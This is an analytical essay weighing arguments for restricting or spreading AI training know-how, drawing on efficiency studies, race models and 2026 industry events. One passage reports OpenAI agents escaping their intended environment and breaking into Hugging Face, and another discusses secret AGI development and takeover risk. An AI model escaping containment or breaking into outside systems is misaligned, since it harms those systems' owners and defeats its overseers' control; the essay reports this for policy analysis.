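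The paper also suggests that cause and effect may run the other way. Developers may have found methods that suit large computers because they were buying them. If so, a developer short of chips might find methods that suit small computers.

### How much of the advantage is secret?

The most direct study of proprietary methods is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and looked at their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For each model they fitted:

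ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, its "secret sauce". The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other term by β and raising 10 to the result converts that term into a compute multiplier. For example, the term for the latest period is 0.69, so shared progress over the study was worth about 7.5 times the compute.

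Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score, mainly among smaller models. The gap reflects more than secret methods, since the researchers' definition of "secret sauce" includes good datasets and teacher models. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The researchers compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5:

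| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 |
| Remainder specific to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The entries don't add up exactly because of rounding. Compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 used its compute rather inefficiently. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute the model used, so the study relies on an outside estimate. If the true amount were ten times smaller, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still most of the gain. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, and compute remained the main driver.

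I think the study is weaker evidence about today's leading companies than its headline suggests. Its coefficients imply that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as a small developer and Anthropic about nine times, but the errors are too large to distinguish either figure statistically from no advantage. The researchers also left out reasoning models, and they report that frontier progress depends less on scale when the ten they had are included. That exclusion matters because most of OpenAI's gain from GPT-4o to o3 came after pretraining. In the 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which includes reasoning models, better methods account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 points that the frontier gained each year, or roughly half.

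### What a lag in know-how costs

If a follower's methods are L years behind the leader's and methods improve by a factor of g each year, the follower needs g^L times as much compute to get the same result. The table gives this multiple for a seven-month lag, and the lag that would set a follower back as much as having a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Yearly gain g | Cost of a seven-month lag | Lag equivalent to a tenfold compute gap |
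|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.9x | 25 months |
| 6x | 2.8x | 15 months |
| 16x | 5.0x | 10 months |
| 60x | 10.9x | 7 months |

If training methods become 3x more efficient each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a seven-month lag in methods has about one-nineteenth of the leader's effective compute. Learning all the leader's methods would raise that only to a tenth.

The 1.9x shortfall can also be expressed as time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown 4.1x a year. If a follower's compute grows at that rate and its methods improve 3x a year, its effective compute grows about 12x a year, and it would make up the shortfall in about three months. On these assumptions, full access to the leader's methods would bring the follower's next model forward by roughly three months.

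I wouldn't use the 16x and 60x rows for this purpose. They come from the falling cost of matching old models, and much of that fall may come from distillation or longer reasoning at answer time. A follower can use both without learning the leader's training methods. The 3x row may be too low because it covers only pretraining.

The seven-month figure is also an assumption. It is close to the measured lag in capability, but the lag in know-how could be much shorter or longer. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

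The formula also treats progress as smooth, but a single breakthrough can matter more than a year of small improvements. By one estimate, the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute, though the models cost more to run. A developer that missed that idea would have been at a tenfold disadvantage until it worked the idea out.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same 3x figure to argue that leaked insights could save an adversary years of progress. That could be true of a group that is years behind in its methods but has the compute to use better ones. A follower that is only seven months behind is unlikely to save years unless the leak includes a breakthrough it wouldn't have found for a long time.

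### Can good methods make up for a tenfold compute gap?

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that efficiency gains probably can't make up for a large gap in computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. An efficiency gain narrows a gap like that only if it helps the poorer company more. If both become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

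A company with few chips could try to invent better methods faster than its rivals. It has a strong reason to look for ways to use less compute, and its training runs are smaller, so a risky idea that fails wastes less. But it also has less compute for experiments and less money for researchers. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

Copying doesn't obviously favour the follower either, because leaders copy too. Economists find that companies benefit from each other's research, but the effect seems too small to close such a gap. In one study, a company's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI admits that this isn't directly comparable. It thinks distillation helps followers more, perhaps several times more, but still not enough to close the gap.

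I find this convincing on whether followers can overtake the leaders, although the author calls the evidence limited and says another breakthrough as big as reasoning models could change the answer. It doesn't settle whether secrecy works. Copying fails to narrow the gap partly because leaders and followers learn from each other. If a leading company kept its own methods secret while still reading everyone else's, followers would fall further behind, even though compute was the main reason they were behind.

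### Who benefits when methods improve

Better methods spread existing capabilities and create new ones at the same time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect means that the same budget buys a better model.

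If a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, the large investor will be the first to reach a new capability as training becomes more efficient. The company reaches it later and the individual later still, but by then the large investor has a more advanced one. So a capability can spread widely while the large investor stays ahead.

The leaders' advantage shrinks if performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and others could catch up. In a direct contest such as financial trading, however, even a small remaining advantage can be worth a lot.

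The basic model assumes that everyone gets the better methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that this was already becoming less true in 2023. OpenAI had published the design and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4. When the leader keeps its methods secret, its own performance still improves, but others have to wait for leaks, departing staff or their own discoveries.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, concludes that proprietary methods could slow them down substantially, but that they would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and a small developer can afford only 10²⁴. If shared methods become 3x more efficient each year, and neither the developer's budget nor the price of chips changes, it will reach that capability in about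 four years. If secrecy reduced that rate to 2x a year, it would take more than six and a half years.

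## What are the arguments for limiting the spread?

Secrecy could delay a small developer by a couple of years, and a rival close behind the leader by perhaps three months. The value of either delay depends on how people would use the time. Some want to keep dangerous models away from careless developers, and some want to give the leading developer time to be cautious. Others want to keep one country ahead of another, or to keep the number of capable developers small enough for them to agree to slow down. People often treat these aims as one, but they require different restrictions.

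### Keeping dangerous models out of careless hands

AI models can already help with cyberattacks, and future ones might help someone make a biological weapon. Whether a particular model gives such help depends largely on which safeguards its developer puts in place and how it tests them, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As more developers become able to train such models, it becomes more likely that at least one will skip the safeguards, or release the weights so that other people can remove them. If each developer independently had a 5% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one would do it would be 23% with five developers and 64% with twenty.

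This supports restricting know-how only if know-how is what the extra developers lack, and usually they lack compute. Suppose the leader can train a model with some dangerous capability using 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer whose methods are seven months behind needs about 1.9 times as much. Secrecy therefore stops only developers with enough compute for 10²⁶ FLOP but not for 1.9 × 10²⁶, because those with less couldn't train the model even with the leader's methods, and those with more don't need them. A well-funded startup might fall in this range for a while, but a terrorist group has far too little compute.

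A terrorist group could also download a model, which would be much easier than training one. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and reports that people expect China to have one just as good within months. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models openly. Restricting know-how would affect this route only by slowing those developers down.

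A lack of computing power only delays people from using a published method, and nobody can take the method back. Researchers published the RSA encryption method in the late 1970s, but most people had to wait until the early 1990s for a home computer fast enough to use it. By then it was too late for a government to withdraw it. Some post-training methods already need hardly any compute. If one of them could make an open-weight model much better at designing pathogens, the main obstacle to doing so would be know-how rather than compute.

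The misuse argument supports restricting methods that are cheap to use and add a lot of dangerous ability. The restriction would have to cover everyone, because careless people can read a published paper too. The argument gives little support to secrecy about how to manage an enormous pretraining run.

### Time to be careful

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom explained why a leading developer's margin over its rivals might matter for safety. He was writing about the control problem, his term for how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend. Part of the solution may depend on the details of the particular system, so nobody can finish that part until the rest of the system works. In Bostrom's example, designing, installing and testing the controls takes another six months. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be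 first, but somebody less careful may overtake a developer that does the same work with only a month's lead.

Making a system safe might also reduce its performance. If the safe version ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, only a developer well ahead of its rivals could use the safe one, even as a stopgap, without falling behind.

Openness shrinks the margin between developers. If they all have the same algorithms, only compute and data still separate them. Bostrom expects this to put more developers near the frontier. With enough of them there, he expects at least one to press ahead without adequate safeguards.

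He still thinks early openness does little harm if the critical stage is far off, because anything published today would probably have spread by then anyway. He also considers openness about safety techniques plainly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already turned similar reasoning into a game in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

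A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the solution is short. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the best team and the second-best. To win, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's, which gives it an expected payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The leader is secure as long as the second payoff is at least as high as the first, so it can choose:

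s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

A team that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) therefore sets its safety level at only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it is 0.6 ahead, the chance falls to 40%.

The table gives the overall probability of disaster from the model's formulas, with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
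|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

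The researchers were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities also increases the danger. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell that it is in a close contest, so it has less reason to take a desperate risk. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

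"Information" here means knowledge of how capable each team is, such as the pretraining losses that Pachocki published, not knowledge of training methods. Sharing methods would probably let more teams compete and bring their capabilities closer together, both of which raise the risk in the model. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity, and they warn that secrecy can hinder trust. So the model contains a reason to share know-how as well as reasons to withhold it.

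### Do leaders spend their leads on safety?

In the model, the leader uses all of its lead for safety because it gains nothing else from being far ahead. A real company could instead use the lead to win customers or train a stronger AI system.

Events in 2026 give some evidence of how AI companies behave. That summer, a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* recounts that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development. The company announced in August that it had stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in early September it released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra.

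OpenAI's two-week pause was about a quarter of the recent average interval between frontier releases. The company gave up some time, but not much, and only after something had gone wrong. We can't tell from this episode whether its lead made the pause possible, because a company in second place might also have paused after such an embarrassing incident.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He is describing his own company, and some of his staff see it differently. Axios quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, as saying that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its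 best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

A few days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to slow down. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable ones. He believes researchers can learn this from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. The lead-time argument in general has this gap, because extra months only help if researchers know how to use them.

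In September, the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei wanted to limit the rate of progress through coordination with other companies. In November he announced some voluntary first steps toward a broader set of rules, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Axios found the same attitude across the industry. Executives and researchers were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint that they didn't think they could safely adopt alone.

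This fits the formula s = Δ / e quite well. The relevant gap is between a company and its nearest rival, and Anthropic and OpenAI are each other's nearest rivals. Keeping American methods out of China does nothing to ease the competition between them. The lead-time argument therefore supports withholding know-how from everyone, including domestic competitors, unless those competitors can agree to slow down together.

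The argument also depends on the size of the lead. Bostrom's example takes six months and Amodei wants a year or two, but hiding methods from a rival seven months behind preserves only about three months. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind even if they couldn't follow American ones at all, and much of the difference would come from no longer being able to distill American models. Avi Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the real American advantage is about nine times as much compute as China. If he is right, American companies already have room for some caution in their competition with China, and keeping methods secret would add only a little more.

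### Rivalry between states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for protecting training methods in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts from the premises that superintelligence will decide military competition between states and that American companies are already developing the methods needed to build it. He argues that the companies must protect these methods at once because China could steal them and use them with its own chips. In his view, protecting model weights could wait a little longer, since stealing GPT-4's weights without the training methods would have gained China little.

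Aschenbrenner estimated that having these secrets was equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more compute. He pointed out that the United States was accepting large costs to restrict chip sales, which perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers, while letting methods worth just as much leak out. He also argued that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for developing superintelligence safely, but a lead of one or two months would leave none.

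The first premise is open to doubt. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. He adds that if superintelligence is powerful enough to outweigh these, it isn't obvious that the United States would still control it.

The estimate of 10x to 100x looks too high for the actual gap. At the yearly gain of about 3x that Aschenbrenner assumed, a 10x advantage takes two years to build up and a 100x advantage takes four. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and in late 2026 they were about seven months ahead. Perhaps the secrets leaked, as he predicted, but the heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu suggests that they are working a good deal out for themselves. Anthropic says Chinese developers have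 stayed close through distillation and loopholes in chip controls, and that a shortage of compute holds them back. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but its account fits the estimates of the lag.

A breakthrough could still be worth far more than the average trend suggests. Aschenbrenner was thinking mainly of whatever would follow ordinary pretraining once text ran short. Reasoning models were such an advance, but OpenAI's secrecy about how it trained them delayed DeepSeek by a few months at most.

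Aschenbrenner gives a historical example in which secrecy helped the side that kept it. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it might work in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard urged him not to publish, and he reluctantly agreed. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly in early 1941 and concluded that it was unsuitable. The Germans had no published result to check his measurement against, so they pursued heavy water, a choice Aschenbrenner considers the mistake that doomed their project.

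That secret lasted because Germany had no working graphite reactor to look at. An AI company that sells its product shows everyone that its method works, so a competitor who gets a bad result has good reason to suspect a mistake and try again. The graphite case is a better precedent for methods that a company uses only internally.

Strict security also slows down the people it protects. Aschenbrenner accepts that it might slow research by 10%, but argues that keeping 90% of one's speed is better than having everything stolen. A 10% slowdown sets the leader back about 1.2 months a year. If complete secrecy keeps a close follower three months further back, the benefit outweighs the lost progress for about two and a half years. If secrecy stops only half of the leakage, that period falls to 15 months. By this rough calculation, the policy seems to make most sense for someone who expects the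 critical period to come soon.

Secrecy might also intensify the race it is meant to help win. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei, who wants to slow AI development, also backs chip restrictions, stronger protection against model theft and measures against distillation. Many in China saw this as an attempt to hold their country down. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, quotes a complaint in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, about "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

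*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, connects this to a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has two players and four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The columnist thinks Amodei is planning for the last one. In the model, that outcome ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. Restricting its access to know-how presumably wouldn't either.

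Supporters of restriction reply that China will race whatever the United States does. If China is already making its maximum effort, secrecy can't provoke it to try harder. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters in September, because "the Chinese won't pause." David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months and said that every month counts.

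That seems too strong, since governments can always spend more. In the 2013 race model, when all capabilities are known, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 45% chance of disaster, and two teams with an enmity of 1 face 42%. A restriction that removed three competitors but doubled the hostility between the other two would therefore lower the risk by only three percentage points. The percentages are artificial, but anyone making the rivalry argument has to explain why secrecy would slow the rival more than it would antagonise it.

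If the argument succeeds, it supports only keeping know-how from rival states. American and allied companies could still share methods with each other, but all of them would need tight security, because a foreign government can steal a shared method from whichever company guards it worst.

### Fewer parties to an agreement

Limiting the spread of know-how would keep the number of developers small, which would make it easier for them to slow down together if none will do so alone. The number of pairs of rivals who must trust each other rises from three with three developers to 45 with ten. Each additional developer also needs monitoring and might refuse to sign an agreement. Bostrom likewise argues, in discussing openness, that a larger pool of competitors makes it harder for them all to avoid a race to the bottom on risk.

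The reaction to Amodei's September essay is modest evidence that a few companies can agree faster than fifty could. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within 48 hours, and OpenAI also promised to admit independent evaluators.

Endorsements are easy to give, however. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Practical difficulties also remain even if the group is small. Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, points out that nobody has yet settled what controlling the speed of AI development would mean or how anyone would enforce it. Satellites could count missiles for Cold War arms agreements, but The New Indian Express observes that a data centre training the next AI model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

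Critics also suspect that the leading companies would benefit most. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it down, and was preparing to go public. Even if their motives are sincere, an agreement among today's leaders could protect their position, especially if they also withheld the methods that newcomers need. This might concentrate power, which would be a serious harm in itself.

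Amodei's defenders can answer that his proposals for evaluators and speed limits constrain the companies at the frontier and leave smaller ones alone. This is a good defence of speed limits, but it doesn't extend to restrictions on know-how, which burden the companies that are behind.

Those companies also limit how long an agreement can last. If Chinese developers kept up their recent pace, they would reach the leaders' present level in roughly eight or nine months, so an American agreement to pause for longer would give up the lead. ChinaTalk thinks the danger is smaller, because followers who learn from American models would slow down if fewer new ones came out. Even so, a long agreement would probably need China's consent. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

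The coordination argument supports withholding know-how from developers outside an agreement, and perhaps sharing some of it with those who join. Bostrom expects developers to have less reason to put speed before safety if they will share in the benefits even when someone else develops the technology first. A follower promised access to the leader's methods would risk losing that access if it broke the agreement.

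## What are the arguments for leaving it free or speeding it up?

Some opponents of restriction want governments and companies to leave the spread of know-how alone. Others want to speed it up by publishing methods that are now secret, or by making companies publish them. A good argument against a publication ban doesn't necessarily support publishing secret methods.

The most widely signed recent statement on this side is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in defence of open-weight models dated 24 July. It had 235 corporate signatories by the time of Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to avoid premature restrictions on open models, treat distillation as a normal technique, and invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. They didn't ask frontier developers to publish their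 training recipes. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI both signed, and both keep their best methods secret.

At the other extreme, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would make nearly all AI research public as soon as somebody does it.

### A lead that nobody outside can see

Keeping the number of capable developers small might help them agree to slow down, but it would also leave a lot of power with very few people. This is most worrying if AI systems begin to do most AI research. A company with a better model than its rivals could use it to build a still better one, and its lead would grow. If the company also kept its progress secret, a handful of people would control a very powerful technology without oversight.

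Large secret projects used to need thousands of workers, any of whom might talk. An AI workforce removes much of that risk. A company could have a few senior researchers direct thousands of AI agents on its own premises, record everything the agents wrote, and erase their memories when convenient. It could move its other staff to unrelated projects and keep selling weaker models to cover its costs. Its data centres would look the same from outside as before.

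Years of secrecy are unlikely. The company would have to keep raising billions of dollars, which is easier with an impressive product to show. It might need customer data to train its best models, and some employee would probably leak. But an acceleration lasting a few months could be over before outsiders had worked out what was happening. A whistleblower might also struggle to convince anyone, because the public has heard so many exaggerated claims about AI.

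Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, makes the best-known case against such secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that three to nine months already pass before the public hears about a new frontier capability. He predicts that a company with AGI would hide it for longer, for fear of a public backlash, faster competitors or a government shutdown.

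In Kokotajlo's scenario, a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks they would most likely end up with superhuman systems that they wrongly believed were aligned. If the systems really were aligned, the same small group could use them to take over the government. Even well-meaning leaders might be tempted to hold on to power, for example to avoid a trial over their earlier reckless decisions.

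Kokotajlo used to think openness was harmful because it would cause a race that somebody careless would win. He changed his mind partly because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever the leader announces. He also thinks the Chinese government would find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

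This doesn't fully answer the argument for a longer lead. In the 2013 race model, the teams are already competing, and the danger depends on how close they are. Openness could bring rivals closer even if it didn't make them try harder. Kokotajlo's better reply is that outside scrutiny makes the leader safer directly, by catching mistakes a small group would miss.

As a remedy, he wants the public to know what the newest systems can do, and at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored access to every model that a company uses internally. Companies would also publish a "safety case", their argument for why they aren't endangering people, and let employees criticise it openly. They would keep the weights secure, and they could do all this without publishing their training recipes or revealing how they filtered data or designed rewards. Competitors would still benefit somewhat, since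 they would learn which lines of research were working and might distill any models they could access.

Publishing the recipes would spread power mainly to other organisations with large clusters. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars in total, as Konwinski (2026) acknowledges in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Spreading power that far might be enough to prevent a single winner, and the *AI 2040 transparency plan* relies on it to keep several companies in several countries near the frontier.

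But some of those organisations might be worse than the current leaders. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei writes that his main fear is an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI, and that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. American methods would help such a project, so publishing them could reduce the current leaders' power but increase an authoritarian government's.

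### Would the frontier stand still if the leader stood aside?

Jeremy Howard proposes that the leading company stop using its best model for frontier research while everyone else keeps access, which directly targets the leader's advantage. Howard wrote in a June 2026 thread, quoted in Willison (2026), that the frontier by definition wouldn't advance then.

The frontier would still move under the ban. The leader could make progress with human researchers, weaker models and new chips, while everyone behind it could use the best model to catch up and then overtake it. The ban would then apply to the new leader.

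A small example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose lab A scores 160 on a capability index and lab B scores 156. A lab gains 14 points a year if its researchers can use the best model and 10 if they can't. (The 14 is roughly the frontier's recent pace on the Epoch index, and the 10 is invented.) Under Howard's rule, A gains 10 points in the first year and B gains 14, so they draw level at 170. They then keep overtaking each other, so each spends about half its time under the ban, and the frontier rises by 12 points a year, compared with 14 without the rule. If five labs were level at the front, only one at a time would be under the ban, and the frontier would rise by 13.2 points a year.

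The rule has more effect if AI does all the research, so that a lab without the best model gains nothing. In that case the frontier stands still for about three and a half months, until B catches up, and then rises by 7 points a year with two labs and 11.2 with five.

Labs might also try to avoid coming first if it meant losing the use of their best research tool. A lab might aim to be a close second, which would slow the frontier further, or keep its best model out of the rankings and use it quietly.

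*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes that any company using a model internally should have to offer it to researchers at rival companies, a rule that would also cover unranked models. Suppose Anthropic leads in coding and Google DeepMind leads in science. Today Anthropic can use its coding model to build a better science model than DeepMind's. If DeepMind could use the same coding model, Anthropic's investment would help DeepMind just as much. Each company would then prefer to let another company pay for a model that automates research, and fewer would rush to build one.

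Such access clearly has value. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool in the run-up to GPT-5. But the essay concedes that the rule would probably speed up overall progress in the short term by making lagging companies competitive again. Coding models also earn so much money that companies would want to build them anyway. A regulator would have to catch companies that gave rivals a weakened version or charged them an absurdly high price.

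Both proposals are more likely to narrow the leader's margin than to slow anyone down. Howard might not mind, since he doesn't want to slow self-improvement. Rivals would get the leader's research tool but would still have to work out its training methods. *Model access for third parties* favours giving independent outsiders access to the best internal models, but it sets aside the case of trailing labs because that raises "a bunch of thorny issues".

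### What outsiders need to know to check a model

In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes the limits evaluators now face when questioning AI companies. METR was preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. Every question it sent them had to be obviously connected to that risk. METR could ask whether any model reasoned internally in a form that people can't read, but not for a detailed description of the companies' training process. All four companies answered no to the question about reasoning.

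Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months, only a tiny group inside METR could discuss the material. When more people saw it, they raised points the group had missed. A friend of the evaluator compared the exercise to inspecting a building's security without blueprints by asking the owner whether he knew of any unlocked doors.

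Some of the research on AI progress relied on published information. Gundlach and colleagues could test improvements that were already public, and Kaplan, Cotra and Denain could analyse OpenAI's pretraining losses after Pachocki released them. But Mertens and colleagues had to use an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute.

Anyone trying to regulate AI would want studies like these, but none of them found a dangerous flaw in a frontier company's training recipe. The lack of examples is weak evidence either way, because companies have published so few recent recipes that outsiders have had little chance to find such a flaw.

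Supporters of secrecy can reply that a few trusted inspectors would be enough. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, led the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in without OpenAI having to publish its training methods. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends a moderate version of this approach. Companies would share information about how far they have automated their own research, Congress would protect whistleblowers, and CAISI would get at least $84 million a year.

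Inspection has its own weaknesses. Somebody has to choose the inspectors, and the people who understand a frontier system best usually work for the company that built it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would therefore let rival companies see each other's research, since they have the expertise to recognize recklessness and a motive to report it. It would later give the public access too, so that anyone could write a risk analysis or check whether a developer had trained a model to be secretly loyal to somebody. The plan admits that companies might avoid potentially embarrassing safety research if they couldn't hide the results.

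The METR evaluator likes the idea of full transparency but doesn't expect it to happen. It would eliminate some extremely valuable trade secrets and a large part of the United States' lead over China. The evaluator thinks auditors working inside the companies are more realistic and could achieve a lot.

The scrutiny argument is therefore a strong one for sharing methods with auditors and safety researchers. It supports publishing them only if a larger group would catch problems that selected outsiders would miss. That seems plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

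### Cheaper AI, and countries without a frontier developer

The July letter's signatories make the economic argument that with more developers, customers pay less, can switch suppliers, and can run a model on their own machines without sending anyone their data. As an example of lower prices, the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (2026) cites Bank of America analysts who found that Kimi K3 cost half as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it was the most expensive Chinese model yet.

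Most users, and most countries without a frontier developer, benefit from open weights rather than from training know-how, which matters more to organisations that want to adapt models or train their own. In the earlier example of a developer with a hundredth of the necessary compute, secrecy added more than two and a half years to the wait for a given capability. Supporters of restriction count that delay as a benefit because the developer might be careless, but it is a loss if the developer is a university and the capability is harmless.

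China's leaders have made openness part of their diplomacy. Premier Li Qiang called for open-source development at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, as Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reported. Xi Jinping stressed the importance of encouraging open source, collaboration and sharing at the same event a year later, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026).

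Moonshot went further than many signatories of the American letter. It released Kimi K3's weights with a technical report and some of its infrastructure, including code for fast attention calculations and for communication between the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. It had already published two of the model's architectural changes, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot claims that these changes, together with a sparser design and better training and data recipes, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for the previous model. Other developers can copy the improvements that Moonshot has published. Moonshot says it shares this work because it believes a broad, open ecosystem is the best place to develop AGI, according to Global Times' *China's Moonshot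 AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*.

Moonshot also had a practical reason to release K3's weights. It had run out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch. Releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own computers (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). American companies also have a commercial interest in the question. Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the July letter, sells more chips if open models spread (Fortune, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, 2026). Anthropic, which declined to sign, makes its money from closed models. The companies' statements are therefore better evidence of who benefits from openness than of whether it is wise.

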